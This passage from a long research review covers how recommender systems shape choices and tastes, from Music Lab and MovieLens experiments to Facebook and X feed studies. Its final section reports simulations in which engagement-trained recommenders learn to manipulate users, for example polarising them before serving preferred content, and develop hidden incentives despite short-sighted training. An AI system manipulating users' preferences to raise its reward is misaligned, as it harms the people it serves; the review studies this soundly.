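The last two methods each lost about 13 per cent of the best possible ranking accuracy. A milder version of the last method kept variety at its original level or slightly above, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers stopped rewarding variety halfway through, variety dropped immediately.

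The restaurants' ratings were real but their reactions were hypothetical, and a real restaurant might not switch cuisine because a formula favoured it. The method also can't work when two creators have exactly the same potential audience, because they will converge whatever the system does.

### Variety per person and variety across people

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) is a major source of the fear that recommenders make everything alike. The researchers simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under a recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. A recommender trained only once produced a little extra overlap, which soon faded. When the recommender retrained at every step on choices it had influenced, the extra overlap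 kept growing, and users did not enjoy their choices more. The users who lost the most enjoyment generally had the most overlap with their nearest neighbour.

The simulation is limited as evidence about production because it adds ten new items at every step, whatever people have chosen. Chaney and colleagues remarked that recommenders could change what there was to recommend, since Amazon and Netflix were already making programmes based on viewing data, but the simulation does not model this.

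Newer simulations suggest that the effect depends heavily on the ranking rule. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) compared six rules on a simulated social network of 1,000 accounts. Ranking by popularity concentrated attention on a few posts, while recommending what similar users had liked kept nearly every post and every creator in circulation. Again, the simulated creators did not adapt their posts to the ranking.

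Popularity ranking may also pick winners more or less at random. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) describes a simulation of a network like TikTok's in which a few messages received nearly all the attention. Across identical runs, the average quality of what people saw varied about eight times as much under popularity ranking as it did when the newest messages came first. A commissioner who studied the winners of one run and ordered more of the same would mostly be copying messages that had won by chance.

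*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, one group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age, sex and country, while the other saw ten that an algorithm had picked from their music listening. The personalised recommendations raised the number of podcasts played by 28.9 per cent. They also reduced the variety of podcasts each person played by 11.5 per cent and increased variety across people by 6 per cent.

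An invented case shows how both can happen. Mia and Tom each split their listening evenly between comedy and true crime, until a recommender steers Mia to comedy alone and Tom to true crime alone. Holtz and colleagues measured variety per person by entropy,

$$-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of someone's listening in category $c$. For Mia and Tom this falls from 0.69 to zero. Variety across people rises, since they used to listen to the same mixture and now have nothing in common. The total audience for each category hasn't changed, so a commissioner who looked only at totals would see no reason to make anything different.

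The per-person figure covers only people who played at least one podcast, and personalisation led many more people to play one, so some of the difference could come from who those extra listeners were. But variety also fell among people who would have listened either way. The recommendations appeared on the home screen, yet plays that began elsewhere rose by about 10 per cent and were about 3 per cent less varied per person, so the effect reached some listening that the recommendations hadn't directly prompted.

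An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found roughly the opposite of the Spotify study. Variety per person held steady or rose, while variety across people fell. Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference to different algorithms, settings and measures. Lee and Hosanagar looked at how sales were spread over products, while Holtz and colleagues looked at categories. The Spotify result also doesn't refute Chaney and colleagues, because Spotify did not update the recommendations during the two weeks, so there was no feedback loop.

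Evidence from TikTok also points to less variety per person. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes bots that watched videos according to set interests. Videos matching those interests quickly became more common, usually within the first 200 watched, and each feed gradually became less varied. In Netflix's simulations, its recommender spread viewing over more titles than a popularity ranking would, but this result is for the whole audience, and each subscriber could still be watching a narrower range.

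When each person watches a narrow range of shows, their combined viewing can support a wide catalogue if their tastes differ, or a narrow one if most of them like the same things. Holtz and colleagues therefore think producers might do best with many cheap niche programmes or a few expensive ones for everybody, depending on how varied people's listening is.

### What creators do when the algorithm changes

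Researchers have measured creators' output much less often than audiences' choices. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews studies in which some creators believed that algorithms favour provocative material and adjusted their work to match, in some cases with clickbait or conspiracy posts. Such beliefs can change what gets made even if they are wrong.

A platform's ordinary tests can miss this kind of change. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a new thumbnail format that a platform launched in two stages. Tests before each launch showed no significant effect, yet the platform's main measures improved afterwards. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to fit the format, or the algorithm may have promoted thumbnails that already suited it, but nobody measured which happened.

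In an ordinary A/B test, both groups of users see the same creators' work, so any change in that work reaches both groups. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a test that divided the creators as well, on Kwai, a short-video platform with over 10 million creators. The researchers recorded how much exposure creators received and how active they were, but not whether their videos became more or less alike. A platform that also classified the videos could use the same design to find out.

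Platforms have also begun to advise creators on what to make. YouTube's Inspiration tab suggests ideas for videos, so forecasting now starts before a video is made. Suppose such a tool predicts that air-fryer recipes will get 10 million views next month and shows that forecast to 1,000 cooking channels. If every channel makes one, the forecast may come true, but the channels will average only 10,000 views each, and viewers will find fewer soup recipes. A tool that pointed each channel towards something people search for and nobody covers would widen the range of recipes.

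*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for studying effects like these. It models users, creators, videos and the platform together. Users' tastes drift with what they watch, and a language model can plan creators' campaigns or predict trends for them. Researchers can change one policy, hold everything else fixed and compare the results. But the simulator draws new videos from a library of set categories, such as dance, comedy and pets, so it could show creators crowding into dance videos but not inventing a new kind of video.

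Other models from 2026 lead to different conclusions because they use different rules. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) treat users, creators and the recommender as one system in which each reacts to the others, and describe creators drifting towards formats known to attract engagement. *After One-Click Video* (2026) considers platforms that show each new video to a small trial audience before promoting it. In its toy model, good videos make up only about 7 per cent of the most promoted group once mass-produced videos designed to pass the trial have tripled the supply of new content.

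In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by contrast, a platform can improve what creators make by refusing to show work below a minimum quality. Some viewers are then shown videos that aren't worth their time, but their attention gives creators a reason to make better work, which benefits viewers who care more. So a platform that can observe quality directly may improve supply, while one that relies on the first few seconds of viewing may ruin it.

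### Funding projects against the forecast

A service could cheaply test whether forecasts narrow its own choices by giving two groups of commissioners the same pitches and the same imaginary budget, showing the forecasts to only one group, and comparing the variety of what each group picks. To find out whether viewers lose anything, the service would also have to make some of the programmes that are forecast to do badly.

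The nearest evidence concerns content that already existed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which an online platform promoted certain content to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75 per cent, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment. They explain that the campaign revealed a strong demand for the promoted content that users' routine behaviour would not have revealed, and that the algorithm learned from it. Finding hidden demand isn't always good for users, but the algorithm had clearly been missing some of it.

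In the equivalent test for commissioning, executives would first discard the pitches they would reject whatever the forecast. They would fund the top-rated projects as usual and choose some of the others by lottery. Both groups would need comparable budgets and equally prominent placement on the screen, so that projects with low forecasts didn't do badly just because they got less money or worse placement. The service would then compare how much viewing each group added and how much each widened the catalogue.

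If the projects chosen by lottery did nearly as well as the others, the forecasts would have been keeping out a lot that people wanted. Viewers would have lost little from the narrower catalogue if nearly all the lottery projects failed, at least judging by what they choose to watch.

Rare hits make this test expensive. *Squid Game* was worth about 42 times its cost to Netflix, so one such success would pay for 40 projects with the same budget even if the other 39 were worthless. Suppose one rejected project in 40 would do that well. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the service would need to fund $n$ projects, where

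$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^n \ge 0.95$$

That takes 119 projects, which would cost about $2.5 billion if each had *Squid Game*'s budget of $21.4 million. A smaller test could easily mislead, because a service that funded 20 rejected projects would have a 60 per cent chance of finding no such hit. A podcast company could fund 119 rejected shows at $20,000 each for about $2.4 million.

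## Does curation change what people like, or only what they pick?

Experiments clearly show that rankings and recommendations change what people choose. There is much less evidence that they change what people like, because most of the experiments collected no data after they stopped steering people's choices.

### What a study would have to measure

The two sisters in the earlier example have the same tastes, but Netflix steered one of them towards Korean dramas in January. In June she watches far more of them than her sister does. She may have come to like them more, but she may also be picking whatever is at the top of her screen, finishing a series she has started, or enjoying something she would always have liked.

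A study could separate these explanations in four steps:

1. Both sisters watch an unfamiliar Korean drama and rate it.
2. The service steers one sister towards Korean dramas and leaves the other alone.
3. The steering stops. For a few months both sisters get the same menu in the same order. The recommender has to ignore what they watched during the steering, or it will go on offering the first sister Korean dramas.
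4. Both watch and rate another unfamiliar Korean drama, with no predicted score or audience figure on the screen.

With large random groups in place of the sisters, the effect on liking is

$$(\bar r_{\text{after}}-\bar r_{\text{before}})_{\text{steered}}-(\bar r_{\text{after}}-\bar r_{\text{before}})_{\text{others}}$$

where $\bar r$ is a group's average rating. If the steered group goes from 3.0 to 3.6 stars and the other group from 3.0 to 3.1, the steering added half a star. Someone who had simply never tried Korean drama, but was always going to like it, would rate the first one highly too, so the formula doesn't mistake discovery for a change in taste. (Stigler and Becker would call the half star skill, and no rating could prove them wrong.)

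It also helps to know what people expected. One person may avoid Korean drama because she knows she dislikes it, and another because she doesn't know whether she would like it. A recommendation can persuade the second person to watch one just by giving her information. The two look the same in a viewing log, which is one reason *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) records what people expect of films they haven't seen.

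None of the main experiments on music, film or television includes all four steps.

### Eight histories of the same songs

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would have been a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by building a small music market, Music Lab, and running it many times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars, and could download the ones they wanted.

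Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned the rest at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second, in a column with the most downloaded at the top.

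The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference in a song's share between each pair of worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs:

$$u_i=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\lvert m_{ij}-m_{ik}\rvert$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is song $i$'s share of the downloads in world $j$. The most detailed figures are in two later papers, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) and *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

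| | Random grid | Ranked column |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most downloaded song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a mid-ranked song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality between songs (Gini), with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Inequality between songs (Gini), without counts | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average gap in a song's share between worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
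| The same gap between groups without counts | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1 per cent, so a gap of 1.3 points is large. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues suspect that this is why experts fail to predict hits. Even a record label that knew exactly how much each listener would like each song could not have known which world it was in.

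Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not how much they liked them. They divide each decision into two steps, trying a song and then downloading it. In their simulation, the counts and the order on the screen influence only the first step. Each song has a fixed chance of being downloaded once somebody has heard it, taken from the people who saw no counts. For the ranked column, the simulation gives a Gini coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the experiment, and a gap between worlds of 1.2 points, compared with 1.3.

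So a change in what people try is enough to produce unequal and unpredictable hits. The simulation doesn't rule out some change in liking, though, because the researchers tuned the strength of the social signal to fit the results. Their more direct argument, that songs with attractive titles were no more likely to be downloaded after a listen, is weak because it relies on people who saw no counts, so it isn't evidence of what the counts do.

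The star ratings leave the question open. In the ranked experiment, people who saw counts gave an average of 3.31 stars, compared with 3.22 for people who didn't. When Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, the averages were 2.70 and 2.55. Popularity may make songs sound a little better, but the counts also led people to better songs, which would raise the average even if nobody's opinion of any song changed. Comparing the same song's ratings in worlds where it was a hit and worlds where it flopped would help settle this.

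The older participants also tried about twice as many songs, 7.7 each compared with 3.6, and their worlds differed less from one another. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unheard. If so, a service could make its hits less arbitrary by getting people to try more things.

Each person took part in Music Lab only once, so it can't show whether anyone's taste in music was different a week later.

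### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts went further in an experiment published in 2008. In two new worlds, they let real download counts build up and then inverted them. The most popular song went to the bottom of the list with the lowest count, the second swapped places with the 47th, and so on. They concluded that the false popularity became real for most songs, but that the very best ones recovered in the long run.

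van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The swap put a worse song ahead of a better one in 20 of the 24 pairs, and the worse song's advantage shrank in every one of them. Among the second half of the participants, the song that had been top before the swap got 75 downloads in one world, against 74 for the song that had been bottom. In the other world it got 99, against 58. Van de Rijt counts both as recoveries, but in the first world the best song had only drawn level with the worst.

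A false lead lasts only if it attracts enough followers. Let $p$ be the share of earlier people who picked the worse option, and $c(p)$ the share of newcomers who pick it after seeing that figure. The lead sustains itself only if

$$c(p)\ge p$$

Suppose 30 per cent of people would pick the worse song unprompted, but by chance 90 per cent of the first group pick it. Each later group is the same size and sees the running total, and the share who pick the song is halfway between that total and 30 per cent. In the second group 60 per cent pick it, which lowers the total to 75 per cent. In the third group about 53 per cent pick it, and the total keeps falling towards 30 per cent as more groups choose.

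Van de Rijt tested this with 5,068 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They made seven choices between pairs of items such as wallpapers, song clips and environmental proposals. Among participants who saw no counts, between 31 and 41 per cent picked the less popular item in each pair. Others saw false counts showing that about 93 per cent of earlier participants had picked that item. The first 100 people shown false counts picked it about half the time, but in all seven cases the item preferred without counts ended up ahead.

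In another version, participants saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same item, the newcomer had no choice and the site recorded that item automatically. If $q$ is the share who pick the worse item when they see both, its share among newcomers is

$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,q$$

This is at least $p$ whenever $q$ is at least one half. The counts raised $q$ to 54 and 55 per cent for two of the seven pairs, and in both the worse item kept its lead. Even when $q$ is 40 per cent, a lead of 93 per cent falls only to 92 among the next newcomers. People in this version followed the crowd mostly because they often had nothing else to pick, rather than by preference. A commissioner who rejects a programme restricts people's choices even more.

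These results concern which item leads, but the size of its lead can stay distorted. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the ranked column to 100,000 listens, the gap between worlds fell only to about 0.8 points, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. A service might correctly identify the favourite from its own chart and still greatly overestimate how much more people liked it.

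Influence may also be stronger outside the laboratory. Music Lab had no advertising, reviews or friends. People who were paid a dollar to answer seven questions may not have cared much what others picked, but they also had little reason to insist on their own taste, which could have made them easier to influence.

### Scores that pull ratings

Many services show a predicted rating before people watch. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and three colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments on the effect of these scores. In two of them, participants saw a score that supposedly came from a recommender, watched a television programme and rated it straight afterwards. Seeing the score moved their ratings towards it, but less when they had reason to think the recommender was unreliable.

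These ratings are closer to a measure of liking than clicks are, because the participants had seen the programme. But seeing a high predicted score may have led them to give a higher rating without changing how much they enjoyed the programme, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this explanation by varying how the score appeared. Graphical displays produced less bias than numbers did, but no display removed it. Matching scales for the prediction and the rating explained only part of the effect.

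The remainder could be either deference to a system that seems to know best or a real change in enjoyment. Asking people for a second rating a month later, without showing them the score, would help tell the two apart.

A wine tasting by Robb Willer and colleagues, which van de Rijt also reanalysed, suggests that this kind of influence has limits. Participants tasted three wines after seeing invented ratings attributed to four earlier tasters. Two of the wines were identical, and 66 per cent preferred the one with the better ratings, counting ties as half. The third was the same wine with vinegar added. The invented ratings placed it above one of the plain wines, but only 17 per cent of participants agreed. Others' opinions seem to matter most when the options are similar in quality, as two competent thrillers may be. Some participants may also have been trying to fit in with what they thought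 others had said.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a similar pattern on a real website, where Muchnik and colleagues ran an experiment on more than 100,000 comments. Comments given one false vote in favour went on to get more favourable votes than others. A false vote against attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel them out. Both kinds of false vote brought in more voters, so the totals partly reflect who decided to vote rather than anyone changing their mind.

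Even if enjoyment doesn't change, shifted ratings can mislead a service. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but sees a prediction of 4.5 and gives it 3.5. The recommender's measured error falls from 1.5 stars to 1, and the service uses her inflated rating to make later predictions.

### Knowing about a film or expecting to like it

MovieLens is a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) used it to find out whether recommendations work by making people aware of a film or by telling them they will probably like it.

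For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes with nearly equal predicted ratings. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure set and one to a recommendation set. Only films in the recommendation set could appear among the "top picks" on the user's home page. When users visited, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the exposure and recommendation sets and asked what rating they expected to give each film and how sure they were. Users therefore noticed some films that the site never recommended to them.

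The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. Among comparable films, they watched 1.2 per cent of the control set. The two ways of counting a film as watched give different results:

| | Added by the survey | Added by a recommendation on top |
|---|---|---|
| Any new rating | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Evidence that the viewing was recent | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |

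A recommendation clearly does more than make people aware of a film. Awareness looks about as important as the recommendation's additional effect on the first measure, but minor on the second. The second measure is probably better, because the survey itself prompted people to rate films they had seen years before.

But some of the 1.8 points may come from people paying more attention to recommended films, rather than from information. A recommended film stayed on the home page until the user completed another survey, and users could click on it to read more, while a film in the exposure set appeared briefly in a list of ten.

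The survey answers provide some support for the information explanation. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. A recommendation had no detectable effect on expectations or certainty on average. For films about which users were completely unsure, it reduced their uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved their expected rating about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction. These are tiny changes, but they probably understate the effect, because anyone whom the recommendation had already persuaded to watch the film dropped out of the comparison. Recommendations also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page from 1.2 to 5.7 per cent. In a later version of the paper, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, conclude that information matters more than awareness, particularly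 for less experienced viewers. (Netflix's researchers, in splitting a recommended title's advantage into selection, exposure and targeting, didn't separate the two.)

In Aridor and colleagues' theory, tastes don't change. A viewer has a fixed liking for each kind of film, but she is unsure how strong it is and learns from what she watches. She also learns about similar films, and the survey contains suggestive evidence of this. Someone who enjoys *John Wick* becomes surer of how much she would like *The Equalizer*. A recommendation can therefore lead her to watch more action films a year later, and in a viewing log this would look just like an acquired taste.

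The experiment can't test the assumption that tastes are fixed. The recommendations continued throughout, and nobody compared how much people enjoyed a type of film before and after. Each user had also rated more than 100 films before the experiment began, so they probably knew their tastes better than most streaming subscribers do.

### Feeds, opinions and habits

The largest experiments on whether curation has lasting effects come from social media, and most of them concern politics. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political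 attitudes did not change significantly.

One explanation is that the algorithm has little effect on attitudes. Another is that it had already changed them over several years, and three months without it were not enough to undo the change.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and adopted more conservative views on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither group changed its party allegiance. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

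That habit is the best evidence here of an effect that outlasts the steering, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the person had changed for good. Someone who follows twenty new accounts will see their posts in any feed. The algorithm may have permanently changed what she sees, which would keep influencing her opinions. A subscriber whose watch list filled up with Korean dramas in January would be in a similar position, as would users in Luo and colleagues' late-night experiment, where the platform's algorithm had learned from the promotion.

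Attitudes can also move quickly. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people fewer hostile partisan posts made them about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made them about two points colder. These changes could fade within another ten days, especially after an election.

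Political attitudes may be easier or harder to change than tastes in entertainment. A single news report can change somebody's view of a war, while learning to enjoy opera may take years. But people also defend their politics as part of who they are, and few feel that way about the shows they watch. These experiments show that researchers can change a feed for weeks and measure the effects, but their results can't be used to estimate how much Netflix changes what people enjoy.

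### The experiment that is missing

Several kinds of experiment provide strong evidence that curation changes what people choose. It also changes their ratings, at least in the minutes after viewing, though some of that change is probably only in the ratings they report, not in how much they like what they watched. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether curation changes lasting taste in entertainment. Music Lab covered only a single visit. MovieLens covered six months, but people received recommendations throughout, so we can't tell whether any change in taste would have lasted without them.

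Tastes may still change despite this gap. Someone like Ruth, whose service made little except reality shows for five years, has had far more exposure than anyone in these experiments, and a seven-week study wouldn't detect habits that take years to form.

A streaming service could run the four-step study without a very large sample. Suppose the steering really changes liking by an average of 0.1 stars, and individual changes have a standard deviation of one star. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance, each group needs

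$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 1^2}{0.1^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

people. The 10,000 subscribers that Netflix planned for its Preview Club would be enough even if half of them dropped out. The hard part would be keeping the steering going for long enough, since a year of Korean dramas is a lot to ask of someone who doesn't like them.

If the steered group ended up liking Korean dramas no more than the others did, the service would be influencing people mainly through the selection it offered, and a better selection could undo most of that influence. If liking did rise, researchers would still need to ask people whether they were glad of the change and what they had stopped watching to make time for the dramas.

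## Would a system trained on engagement steer people's tastes?

A system trained on engagement could steer people's tastes even if no one at the company intended it to. In simulations, recommenders trained to maximise engagement over many sessions have learned to change users' tastes in ways that bring more clicks later. Training a recommender only to get the next click doesn't reward it for changing tastes, though it may still do so as a side effect. In nearly all of this work, researchers programmed the simulated users' tastes to respond to recommendations, so the results show what training can produce but not how much real services change people's tastes.

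### How the incentive arises

Imagine a viewer who gets one recommendation each evening. If it is a comedy, there is a 50 per cent chance that she watches it. For a reality show the chance starts at 30 per cent, but it rises by 10 points each time the service recommends one, up to 80 per cent. The number of programmes she can be expected to watch depends on how many evenings we count:

| Evenings counted | Comedies every evening | Reality shows every evening |
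|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A recommender trained to maximize viewing in a single evening would pick comedies. One trained to maximize viewing over ten evenings would pick reality shows, even though the viewer watches less at first, because she comes to like them.

Reinforcement learning can find such a strategy by trial and error. It looks for the recommendations that maximise

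$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, for example 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At zero, only the current evening matters. To say that the system has an "incentive" to change her taste means only that doing so would raise this total. The software needs no concept of taste, since training simply makes the sequences that led to more viewing more likely.

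Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why a service benefits more from some tastes than others. It may have more to offer people with a certain taste, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Because of the first, a service with many reality shows would gain if its recommender got people to like them, and the extra viewing would then seem to justify commissioning more.

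### Training that was meant to be short-sighted

Setting $\gamma$ to zero may not remove the incentive, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They pointed out that a news recommender can become more accurate either by predicting its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. An incentive to change users is "hidden" if the trained system behaves as if it weren't there, and changing the training method can reveal it.

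In their simplest test of this, a program plays a game against its past self. Cooperating loses it half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages minus half a point. A program trained only on the current round should still defect, and with ordinary training it did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs now often cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores at selection and so were copied more. A different algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs without any selection, even though the researchers had set it to ignore the future. It tended to repeat its choice from the previous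 round, so it was often cooperating when it received the high scores that its earlier cooperation had produced.

Cooperating in this game means giving up reward now to improve one's position later, which is also how the recommender in the ten-evening example gains from reality shows.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing a type of article made users more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60 per cent accuracy, it changed them more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

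Something similar could happen at a company that trains its recommender on single clicks but keeps whichever version has the best figures after a month. This selection would favor versions that happened to make users easier to please, even though none was trained to do so.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender that looked ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. A "strong left" user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research into polarisation on social media, that articles from the opposing side make partisans keener on their own side.

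The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing user centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed where the user stood. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click. For right-wing users, it swapped left-wing and right-wing articles. Centrists, whom the recommender had no way to polarise, mostly got centrist articles.

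Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, an algorithm exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The ten-evening recommender in the earlier example meets this definition because it would have picked comedies if the viewer's taste had been fixed. The one-evening recommender picks comedies either way, so it doesn't meet the definition.

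The polarising strategy got about as much engagement as a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source. Yet the recommender learned the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it. A company could therefore end up with a recommender that polarises people for very little extra engagement, and it would not be able to tell from its engagement figures.

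### Estimating "natural" changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues wanted a company to be able to predict, before using a new recommender, how it would change people's tastes. They trained a model on records of what a service had shown its users and what those users chose. The model estimates each person's current tastes and predicts how these would develop under a different recommender.

People's tastes also change for other reasons, so the company needs a baseline for the prediction. Ideally, it would know how someone's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything on offer. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues used how people's tastes would change with random recommendations, and called these changes natural preference shifts.

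The method was tested on simulated users, whose true tastes could be checked. Their tastes were points on a circle, and users in some regions chose more predictably, which made them more rewarding to serve. Users also tended to adopt tastes that suited what they expected the service to offer, a little like Elster's fox. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove nearly all of them into one region. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. They drifted in the opposite direction when recommendations were random.

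To discourage this, the researchers changed what the recommender maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\Big]$$

All three terms score the items the person chose. The first uses the person's tastes at that time, $u_t$. The second uses the tastes they started with, $u_0$, and the third uses the tastes they would have had with random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count, and in the experiment all three terms counted equally. For Ruth, the third term would measure how much she would have enjoyed this year's reality shows if random recommendations had formed her taste.

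| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by starting tastes | Score by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that people would on balance have disliked if their tastes had developed naturally. The added terms largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is almost 30 per cent, which few companies would accept voluntarily. It leaves engagement lower than the short-sighted recommender achieved.

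These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users' tastes change. The added terms still worked when the researchers had to learn this from the records. The learned model ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it overestimated the combined score of the recommender without those terms, giving 7.17 when the true value was 3.36.

Random recommendations are also a questionable baseline. Ashton and Franklin objected to using them, and as with any baseline that keeps the same catalogue, most of Ruth's change of taste would count as natural.

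### Amplification without a long-term goal

Facebook researchers studied how a recommender with no long-term goal can still strengthen people's tastes. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, modelled matrix factorization, the method Netflix used around 2015. The system gives each item a score $s$ for each user and converts it into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The actual chance is

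$$\sigma(s) + g\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = K s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here $g$ measures how easily the person is influenced, $\alpha$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and $K$ is about 2.33. The drift $r(s)$ is positive for items the person already leans towards and negative for the rest.

Suppose an item's score and $g$ are both 0.5. The system predicts a 62 per cent chance that she will like the item, but the actual chance is 79 per cent. The system raises the score to fit her response, but the drift then applies to the higher score, so the next prediction is also too low. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items are varied enough, the only resting point is complete indifference, and any preference, however slight, moves the system away from it permanently. Retraining therefore never reaches a performatively stable point that reflects any taste.

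In the simulations, the system came to recommend a small group of items almost exclusively. It also found rare items for users inclined to like them. Even when these made up only 0.1 per cent of the catalogue, the system grew increasingly likely to recommend them, helped by more ordinary items that resembled them.

Much of this follows from the assumption that people's leanings always exceed the prediction. The gap narrows at high scores but never closes, and the model doesn't account for boredom. A viewer who tires of thrillers after the tenth would lower the score and might stop the spiral.

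### Choosing the menu itself

A streaming service chooses a whole screen of titles, and the viewer picks one. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model this directly. In each round the recommender shows a menu $K$ of $k$ items from a catalogue of $n$, and the person picks item $i$ with probability

$$\frac{f_i(v)}{\sum_{j\in K} f_j(v)}$$

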